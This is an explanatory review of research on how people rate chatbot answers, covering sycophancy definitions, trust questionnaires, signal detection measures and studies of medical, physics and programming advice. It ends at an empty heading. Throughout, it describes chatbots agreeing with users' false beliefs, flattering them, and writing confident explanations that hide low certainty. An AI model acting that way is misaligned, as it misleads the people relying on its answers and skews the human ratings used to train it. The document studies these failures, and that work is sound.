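# How people judge the quality of chatbot information, and whether agreeable answers seem more accurate

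## What it means to rate a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a program that writes answers to whatever a person types. Widely used chatbots run on large language models, which learned to produce text from very large collections of writing. People ask them about tax rules, rashes, history homework and family arguments. They usually cannot or do not check the answers, so they judge them by what is on the screen. Researchers want to know how accurate these judgements are, and much of the recent work tests the suspicion that people think better of an answer when it agrees with them. This also matters to developers, who use people's ratings to train chatbots.

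Suppose a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and asks how many days to spend there. A correcting reply explains that the capital is Paris, that Nice is a city on the Mediterranean coast, and that three days would be plenty. An agreeing reply confirms that Nice is the capital and also recommends three days. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the claim about Nice as an example of the narrow factual statements on which earlier research tested chatbots.

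**Correctness** is whether a reply is factually right, whatever the user's opinion. An atlas can settle it for the replies about the capital. **Perceived accuracy** is how right the user believes a reply to be, so someone who is sure about Nice may well give the agreeing reply the highest rating. **Information quality** is a wider judgement that covers accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, so a reply with a serious error can still rate well if it is readable and answers the question about days. Trust is whether the user would rely on the chatbot, and usually concerns the chatbot more than the single reply. Satisfaction is whether the user was pleased. The same person's judgements can differ across these measures. For example, the user might look at a map, accept that the correcting reply was accurate, and still resent being corrected.

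### Agreement, validation and warmth

A reply can be agreeable in several ways. **Agreement** means taking the user's side on a claim, an opinion or a course of action ("Yes, Nice is the capital of France"). **Validation** means praising or affirming the user, apart from the content of the answer ("You obviously know your geography"). **Warmth** means writing in a kind, friendly way ("What a lovely trip to be planning!"). A warm reply can still tell the user that the capital is Paris.

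*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) similarly distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it evaluates the position, the work or the person. Most of the excessive praise in that research was for what users had produced, and less often for their personal qualities. A model can also validate a user while disagreeing with them. In a hypothetical example from Cheng and colleagues, a user confesses to having done something wrong and the model replies, "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but still affirms the user.

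**Sycophancy** is agreement or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. Agreeing with a user who correctly says that Paris is the capital of France is not sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which the model echoes a false claim, from genuine agreement. It does not make a similar distinction for praise, and labels any exaggerated praise of the user sycophantic, deserved or not.

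Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter rule with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet:

- The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
- The reply shifts towards that cue.
- The shift costs the reply something as a source of knowledge, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined or a needed caveat unsaid.

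Under Li and colleagues' rule, politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy are not enough to make a reply sycophantic, but a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence. If the chatbot had answered the question about Nice with accurate hotel prices and never mentioned Paris, Li and colleagues would have grounds to call it sycophantic, while a researcher checking only the stated facts would find no errors. They have so far tried the rule only in a pilot of 48 items.

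Combining all this into one number loses information. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and that a fix for one might not help the other. Human ratings have the same problem. If a reply agrees with a false claim and also compliments the person who made it, a high rating doesn't show whether people liked the agreement or the compliment.

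Psychologists also use "agreeableness" in an older sense, to mean how cooperative and considerate someone tends to be. It is one of the "Big Five", the broad traits they commonly use to describe personality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions* uses the term for a trait of the participants. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, which introduces a questionnaire for spotting sycophancy, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) instead had participants fill in a short Big Five inventory about the chatbot. A correlation with "agreeableness" can therefore refer to the personality of either the participant or the chatbot, and neither is the same as agreeing with a claim.

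### How researchers collect judgements

The most common tool is the rating scale. Rehani and colleagues measured information quality with a single five-point item, from "very poor" to "very good". They asked separately about trust and about how satisfying, pleasant, enjoyable and exciting it would be to talk with the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also measured response quality, trust and the intention to return separately, each on a seven-point scale. With only one overall rating, researchers can't tell whether a reader found an answer accurate or enjoyed it.

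Another method is to show people two answers to the same question and have them choose one. Comparing answers is often easier than assigning a number, but a choice only ranks the two, and both may be wrong. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These cost the company almost nothing and collect ratings from real users on their own questions, but only from people who bother to click, and the buttons don't record why they clicked. The user who believes in Nice could press thumbs-up for the geography, the itinerary or the tone.

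The words on rating scales are a weak point because researchers define them differently or not at all. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) reviewed 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 and found more than 27 different criteria. The most common was "overall quality", used in 40 papers. Liang and Li grouped "correctness" with fluency and grammaticality, as part of writing quality. The papers they reviewed concerned open-ended small talk, where there may be no fact to get right, and the field has changed a good deal since. Still, a high rating for "correctness" is hard to interpret without knowing what the raters were told it meant.

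Finally, researchers can observe whether people follow a chatbot's advice. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a description of a patient and had them choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment within days, and looking after the problem at home. Participants then read advice from an AI model and chose again. The researchers counted switching to the AI's recommendation as reliance. This method works only when the participant's first choice differs from the AI's recommendation, which was the case for 146 of the 385 participants. It also measures only influence, because people may follow advice they doubt if ignoring it seems riskier, and may follow bad advice as readily as good.

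### What a trust score contains

Cheng and colleagues measured trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), originally designed for research on robots. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) lists sixteen words and short phrases, and participants rate how well each fits the machine or person in question, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). They can also tick "Does Not Fit", for example if they are unsure whether software can have integrity. Eight of the items, including "reliable", "consistent", "competent" and "skilled", measure the belief that the chatbot is capable, which Cheng and colleagues call performance trust and Ullman and Malle call capacity trust. The other eight, including "sincere", "candid" and "principled", measure moral trust, the belief that the chatbot has integrity. Each score is the average of its eight ratings.

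A later version has twenty items and adds a subscale for benevolence. According to *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), the subscale's four items are "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill", and they count towards moral trust. A friendly manner can raise this version's trust score directly, because the score includes friendliness. It might also raise the other subscale scores. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, report that the subscales tend to correlate highly, often above 0.50, and that statistical analysis usually finds two factors rather than the questionnaire's four or five dimensions. In one experiment, however, news about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than the others, and Malle and Ullman do not conclude that people are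 unable to separate the dimensions.

Kopka and colleagues think that most trust questionnaires measure how trustworthy a system seems, because the questions are about its properties, and miss whether the person trusts it. Their TAIGHA scale measures a reader's reaction to one piece of health advice from AI. The reader rates ten statements from 1 to 5. Five express trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five express distrust, for example that following the advice could pose health risks, or that the thought of taking it into account makes the reader tense. Both sets include beliefs and feelings, and the short form keeps one of each from each set.

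Neither questionnaire measures whether an answer is correct. On the MDMT, a user can rate the chatbot as highly competent and still think it made a mistake about Nice, since competent advisers sometimes make mistakes. TAIGHA comes closer to rating a particular answer, with items on whether the advice should lead to better health, but someone who confidently trusted dangerous advice would still score high. When Kopka and colleagues tested the scale against behaviour, they looked at whether participants who trusted the AI switched to its recommendation, not whether the recommendation was right. The correlation between trust and switching was moderate, at 0.35, so trust accounted for about 12% of the variation in who switched. An older general-purpose questionnaire, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, correlated more weakly with switching, at 0.24.

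### Discrimination and response bias

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by asking people directly how accurate an answer is and checking the answers independently. Another difficulty remains. Suppose, for example, that a rater reads 100 chatbot answers, 80 of them correct, and marks each one accurate or inaccurate.

| Invented example | 80 correct answers | 20 wrong answers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
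| Rater says "accurate" | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Rater says "inaccurate" | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Share called accurate | 90% | 70% | 86% |

On average, this rater looks well informed, because they call 86 of the 100 answers accurate and 80 actually are. But they accepted 14 of the 20 errors, or 70%, and rejected eight accurate answers. Their verdict is right 78 times (72 accurate answers accepted and six errors caught), two fewer than if they had marked every answer accurate without reading any.

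Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates two aspects of a rater's performance. **Discrimination** is how well the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones. **Response bias** is a general readiness to say "accurate", whether or not the answer is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to people who receive advice from AI. In that paper, the hit rate is how often people follow correct advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. For ratings, the equivalents are the share of correct answers that the rater calls accurate (0.90 here) and the share of wrong answers called accurate (0.70).

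The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.90) − z(0.70) ≈ 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The formula is based on a model in which each answer gives the rater some impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary widely but are stronger on average for correct answers, and the rater says "accurate" whenever the impression passes a certain cut-off. A d′ of 0.76 means that the average correct answer is about three quarters of a standard deviation above the average wrong one on this scale, so the two groups overlap heavily. Choosing between one correct and one wrong answer, this rater would pick the correct one about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. A d′ of zero would mean that the rater accepted wrong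 answers exactly as often as correct ones.

Response bias is the position of the cut-off. Its measure, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. Here it is about −0.90, and a negative value means the rater is lenient. Berger and colleagues show that leniency improves results when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, and in the ten datasets they analysed the AI was right 77% of the time. Accepting every answer beats the imaginary rater for the same reason, but it also means accepting every error.

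If the chatbot becomes more agreeable, the rater might become more lenient about every answer and accept 77 of the correct answers and 17 of the wrong ones (these numbers are also invented). Average perceived accuracy rises to 94%, but d′ barely changes (0.74), so the change is almost all response bias. Alternatively, the chatbot might have begun to endorse users' false beliefs, so that its agreement makes only the wrong answers more convincing. The rater then accepts 72 correct answers, as before, but 17 wrong ones. Average perceived accuracy rises less, to 89%, but d′ falls to about 0.25, which means the rater can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones.

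*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) shows how the method can separate discrimination from response bias. The training session used 50 AI-generated pictures and only seven real ones, so the analysts might merely have learned to say "AI" more often. But d′, the measure of discrimination, rose by 0.36, while the shift in c, the measure of response bias, was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An experiment on agreeable chatbots needs both measures, because an average rating cannot show whether agreement changes people's discrimination, their response bias, or both.

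## How well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones

People's ability to spot a chatbot's mistakes varies widely between experiments. In one experiment on medical advice, participants accepted 75% of the accurate answers and 23% of the inaccurate ones. In another, they accepted 95% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. Both recruited ordinary adults online, so the difference probably has more to do with the answers and how participants came across them than with the participants themselves.

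### A good result and a poor one

In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), participants did well at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The study surveyed 115 adults in August 2025, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Each participant read 15 short exchanges in which a user describes a symptom and a chatbot gives advice. Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI tool to write three exchanges for each of five complaints, with a mixture of accurate and inaccurate advice, confident and tentative wording, and answers with and without a disclaimer. They judged ten of the answers accurate and five inaccurate, but no clinician checked their judgements.

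The quoted errors are false reassurances. In one, the chatbot tells a user to ignore heartburn, saying it is never dangerous. In another, it attributes a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and recommends rest and water. After each exchange, participants rated the statement "I think the advice is accurate" on a seven-point scale.

| Share who agreed that the advice was accurate | Two accurate answers | Inaccurate answer |
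|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 79% and 87% | 27% |
| Rash | 65% and 86% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 80% and 70% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 73% and 76% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 75% and 62% | 17% |

Every accurate answer did better than every inaccurate one. Denecke and Gabarron do not calculate d′, which measures how well people distinguish the two, but their counts give a rough value of 1.43, with almost no response bias. That value corresponds to choosing an accurate answer over an inaccurate one about 84 times in 100. This is respectable, but participants rejected the wrong advice outright only 58% of the time, and more than a third accepted the answer about the headache.

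Inaccurate advice also scored about two points lower for trust on a seven-point scale, by far the clearest effect in the analysis. Age, gender, self-rated health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference. It is less clear what the trust score measured. The survey statements that Denecke and Gabarron list concern accuracy, confidence, willingness to follow the advice and the wish for a second opinion, so "trust" may be another name for one of these.

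The chatbot's tone had little effect on how confident participants thought it sounded. For accurate advice, the average confidence rating was about 5.4 out of 7 when the wording was confident and 5.3 when it was tentative. For inaccurate advice, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. Participants apparently found the chatbot confident when they thought it was right, whatever the wording. The tentative wording may also have been too mild to notice (one version relied on the word "probably"), and Denecke and Gabarron did not test whether readers could tell the two tones apart.

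Disclaimers did not reliably make participants want a second opinion. Depending on the exchange, 50% to 89% wanted one after advice with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% after advice without one. The 89% was for incorrect heartburn advice, which would have given people good reason to ask someone else anyway. Because the 15 exchanges did not cover every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, Denecke and Gabarron treat their results as exploratory.

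Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found that people were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them. Any errors were GPT-3's own. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, marking it "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and their combined marks put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

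In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten questions, with one answer to each question. The answers came at random from a pool containing 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy GPT-3 answers. Participants did not know the source of the answers. They judged whether each answer was valid, yes or no, and gave it several ratings from 1 to 5.

| Average judgement | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 | Doctors |
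|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

*NEJM AI* published a later version as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). Kopka and colleagues cite the research as showing that patients often trust AI's recommendations more than clinicians', even when the AI is demonstrably wrong. The results support a weaker claim, partly because the participants were members of the public imagining themselves as patients. They rated the low-accuracy answers slightly above the doctors', but the only significant differences that Shekar and colleagues report in these four judgements are between the high-accuracy answers and the doctors'.

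The doctors' answers were also a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, a news article about the research, notes that doctors usually post on such forums voluntarily and probably do not aim to write the most thorough answers they can. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing which were which, and these physicians found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants who thought GPT-3 was about as good as the doctors therefore agreed with these experts.

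Participants were bad at telling the two groups of GPT-3 answers apart. Their verdicts give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.52, equivalent to picking the better of two answers about 64 times in 100. They were also extremely lenient, with a response bias (c) of about −1.4.

### Why the two results differ

Errors were probably harder to see in the MIT experiment, and some of the answers classed as low-accuracy may not have contained any. Shekar and colleagues gave an answer three points for each physician's "Yes", two for each "Maybe" and one for each "No", and put answers with a total of nine or less in the low-accuracy group. An answer with one "Yes" and three "Maybes" would score nine, so the group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. A participant who accepted one of these had not necessarily missed an error.

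The grading may also have been harsh. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI marked them lower than those who did not, and three of the four original graders were among those who knew. If knowing also lowered their original marks, some of the "low-accuracy" answers were more accurate than their label.

Real errors can also be vague. One person on HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). GPT-3 replied that it might, but that this wasn't guaranteed. The doctor replied that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. Either answer sounds reasonable when read alone, and few people outside medicine could tell which is right. By contrast, most adults have had heartburn or know someone who has, so they can at least doubt a claim that it is never dangerous. Neither experiment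 tested experts, but the HealthTap questions required more expertise.

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants rejected the wrong advice about heartburn most often, at 77%, while only 42% rejected the wrong advice about chest pain. These figures do not fit the researchers' suggestion that false reassurance about chest pain and fever in children stands out because these are well-known dangers, while rashes and heartburn leave more room for mistakes. How far the chatbot overreached seems to be a better explanation, since a claim that something is never dangerous is easier to object to than a guess about eye strain that might well be true.

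Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey could also compare the wrong answers with correct ones. They read the exchanges in a fixed order, and in the numbered list the wrong answer is always the second of three about the same complaint. They had presumably just read good advice about heartburn when they reached the bad advice, and they could go back and change their earlier ratings. Shekar and colleagues' participants saw one answer to each question and moved on. This may be the most important difference between the designs, because chatbot users usually see one answer too.

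The question format explains some of the leniency, but little of the gap in discrimination. Shekar and colleagues required a yes or a no, so doubtful participants had no neutral option. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 19% of the ratings of wrong advice were neutral. Counting all the neutral ratings as acceptances would make that group look noticeably more lenient, but its d′ would still be about 1.3.

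### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

The largest of these experiments produced the weakest discrimination. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, recruited 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. In June 2025 they showed each person a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some participants saw a correct answer, and others saw a version with an error that the researchers had planted:

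- The correct gardening answer recommends watering a snake plant sparingly and keeping it out of direct sun. The incorrect version recommends watering it every day and putting it in direct sun.
- The physics question asks how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons. The correct answer divides force by mass and gets 2 metres per second squared. The incorrect version multiplies them and gets 8.
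- The medical question asks for the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer starts at 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect version at 500 mg.

Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the response's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect answers 3.63. With so many participants, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, choosing the one with the higher rating would identify the correct answer only about 55% of the time.

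The errors were obvious to anyone who knew the subject. Someone who remembered from school that force equals mass times acceleration could have caught the physics error in seconds. Yet among participants who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the gap between correct and incorrect answers depended on the topic.

People think they do better than this. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users the month before, Warren and colleagues found that 95% were at least somewhat confident in their ability to evaluate a chatbot's accuracy. Most also said they check answers at least sometimes, most commonly by searching online. The experiment may underestimate how well people judge answers they care enough about to check, because it measured first impressions from a screenshot. However, only 14 of the 1,000 survey respondents said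 they always check.

Warren and colleagues mainly wanted to test factuality indicators, on-screen features meant to help people judge an answer. Some participants saw a label showing high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a more prominent bubble with the same information as the label. Others saw icons for sources, either alone or with a sentence expressing more or less confidence. A control group saw only the answer.

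The indicators changed first impressions slightly. Participants trusted answers with plain confidence labels or source icons a little more than answers with percentages. Answers with high-confidence indicators received an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for answers with low-confidence indicators. The researchers had assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answers were correct, yet the indicators affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Real indicators would be more useful if they were well calibrated. The effects of confidence and correctness appeared to add together, so an indicator that was always right might roughly double the gap in ratings between correct and incorrect answers, from 0.15 to 0.30 of a point, which would still be small.

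Participants then learned whether the answer had been correct, and rated their trust and overall impression again. Before the reveal, trust was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Afterwards the difference was 1.9 standard deviations, and the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer turned out to be correct and fell by 1.42 points when it turned out to be wrong. Overall impressions rose by 0.43 points and fell by 1.85 points, respectively. Trust fell most when the chatbot had expressed high confidence in a wrong answer.

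So people care a great deal about correctness, but before the reveal most participants could not tell whether an answer was correct. The follow-up question probably exaggerated the change in ratings, since it reminded participants whether the answer had been correct just before asking them to rate it again. Even so, people who press thumbs-up on a real chatbot, like Warren and colleagues' participants before the reveal, usually haven't been told whether the answer is correct.

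### When discrimination is fair and when it collapses

The three experiments used different scales and different kinds of error, so their results are only roughly comparable. The third column of the table is calculated from d′ for the two medical experiments and from the difference in average ratings for the large experiment by Warren and colleagues.

| Experiment | Judgement of correct or better answers, then incorrect or worse ones | How often ratings would favour the right answer |
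|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron | 75% and 23% called accurate | About 84 in 100 |
| Shekar and colleagues | 95% and 87% called valid | About 64 in 100 |
| Warren and colleagues | 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy | About 55 in 100 |

People seem to tell correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well when an error contradicts something they already know or have just read. They do much worse when they see only one answer and the error is in a detail they had no prior opinion about, such as a dose. Nobody has yet tested this directly by showing the same errors with and without another answer for comparison. The physics question also suggests that people can miss errors in things they ought to know, since many participants had presumably seen the formula at school.

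People may fail to tell better answers from worse ones even when experts think the differences are important. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants read chatbot answers about abuse that involves technology, such as someone tracking a partner's phone. They rated how confident they felt about each answer and how difficult it was to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the imperfect ones. But only 22 answers counted as perfect, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The difficulty ratings also may not reflect quality, because an incomplete answer can be very easy to follow.

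People can miss incorrect answers even when they have the chance to check them. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir and colleagues gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to programming questions. One answer in each pair was by ChatGPT and the other was by a person on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Participants could search the web and test the code, and all of them tested at least some of it, but they still failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers. On average, they rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's, and they preferred the human answers about two thirds of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases.

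Seven of the 12 participants blamed the clear, thorough explanations for their mistakes, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between expertise in the topic and missed errors, but with only 12 people, the study could detect only a very strong one. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the ChatGPT of 2023 got 52% of the researchers' wider set of programming questions wrong and later models write much better code. People may not get better at judging answers as models improve, though, because the remaining errors are likely to be less obvious.

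### Correct answers that people reject

People also reject correct answers. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 30% of participants rejected one of the accurate answers about a child's fever. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about gardening or physics. This apparent caution lowered the ratings of correct and incorrect medical answers alike, so it changed response bias without improving participants' ability to tell the two apart.

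Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, studied accurate advice that goes against common sense. They published their plans in advance and then surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read about one person trying to lower their cholesterol and another with chest discomfort. Half read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting down on saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room. The others read unexpected advice that the researchers also considered accurate. They read that the person with high cholesterol could eat full-fat dairy while cutting down on carbohydrates, and that the person with chest discomfort should treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

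Participants rated the credibility of advice that matched expectations at an average of 3.46 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 3.12 for advice that did not. The gap was 0.20 points for the cholesterol question and 0.48 for the chest discomfort question. If people judge accuracy partly by whether an answer fits what they already believe, they will reject correct answers that surprise them. They will also accept wrong answers that fit their beliefs, but this experiment can show only the rejections because it included no wrong answers.

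Doubting the chest advice may have been reasonable, however. Staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, which is far worse than losing an evening to an unnecessary emergency room visit for acid reflux. A reader could think the advice was probably right and still be unwilling to risk a life by following it. Landrum and colleagues also asked whether the person should take the advice, and the gap was again wider for chest discomfort. Part of the lower credibility rating may therefore reflect the danger of being wrong rather than a belief that the advice was false.

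In the same experiment, Landrum and colleagues tested the effect of source labels by telling participants that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They varied the label separately from the type of advice. Participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources was not significant, so there was no evidence that describing the AI as medically specialised made its advice more credible. Participants also rated the human nurse as more competent, at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the AI nurse and 4.9 for ChatGPT.

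A label can be useful evidence if nurses are more reliable than chatbots, but people who discount every answer from AI will also discount the correct ones. In a smaller experiment with 100 participants, Shekar and colleagues found that the label "Doctor" raised trust in high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, compared with the label "AI", but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Participants may have noticed some difference in quality, although the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

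The effect of a label also depends on the reader. Landrum and colleagues measured scepticism of medicine by asking participants how far they agreed with certain statements, for example that home remedies are often better than a doctor's. More sceptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Scepticism did not correlate significantly with competence ratings for ChatGPT or the human nurse.

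In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants who generally trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants who considered themselves familiar with the topic were also less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

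## How confidence, length and cited sources affect perceived accuracy

Readers who cannot check an answer can still judge it by how confident it sounds, how long and detailed it is, how well it reads and whether it cites sources. Psychologists call such features cues when people use them to judge something they can't observe directly. A cue is valid if correct answers have it more often than incorrect ones. Relying on a valid cue helps readers tell the two apart, while relying on an invalid one makes them more or less lenient towards all answers, or even more likely to believe the incorrect ones.

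### Assertive wording

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. Five language models of the time summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for some answers, and to be cautious and uncertain for others, as if unfamiliar with the topic.

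Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then marked the answers for several kinds of error. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The tone instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers also checked a sample more carefully themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
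|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented material in the request, such as an article to summarise.

The evidence that the assertive answers were less accurate is weaker. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 inaccurate answers out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' reports would suggest that the assertive answers were more accurate, and there is no sign of that.

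The crowdworkers' reports may partly reflect their general impression of an answer. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers to a different question. Crowdworkers rightly called these irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The influence could run either way, since a good answer may also seem more assertive.

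In Denecke and Gabarron's medical survey, where the tentative wording was much milder, tone had little effect.

### Stated uncertainty

Assertive wording would be a valid cue to accuracy if chatbots sounded sure only when they were likely to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far chatbots are from this. A language model assigns probabilities to possible words, and researchers can use these to calculate the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Users normally see only the text, so a model might give its answer a probability of 46% and still write an explanation that leaves the reader 95% sure.

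In the main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

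Calibration is how well confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a well-calibrated reader gives a group of answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them are. To calculate the calibration error, Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into bands by confidence and combined the mismatches in each band:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

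If 60% of answers are correct, a reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct has a calibration error of 0.30. A reader who gives every answer a 60% chance has a calibration error of zero, but their ratings don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one (0.5 for guessing). The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between the model's confidence and the readers' confidence on these two measures.

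| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

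With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they were poorly calibrated mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. The models' probabilities were a much better guide to which answers to doubt, but the explanations did not reflect them.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models wrote that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. Readers' own confidence fell as the wording became less certain. The researchers then simulated a chatbot that states its real confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or below, and "sure" when it was above 75%. Matching narrowed the discrimination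 gap for all three models. It also narrowed the calibration gap for the two models tested on multiple-choice questions, and on the trivia questions readers became better calibrated than the model.

These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results in the same data. For GPT-3.5, average discrimination across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, lower than 0.69 but still better than 0.59. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who learned that they could rely on the wording might make better use of it.

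Readers who doubt an answer may still not know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not improve their choices. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the chatbot's answers.

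Confident wording is a valid cue to accuracy when it reflects the model's actual confidence, but it is misleading when it comes from an instruction or a habitual style. Even wording that matched the model's confidence perfectly would leave some errors hard to spot, because the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one about a quarter of the time.

### Length and detail

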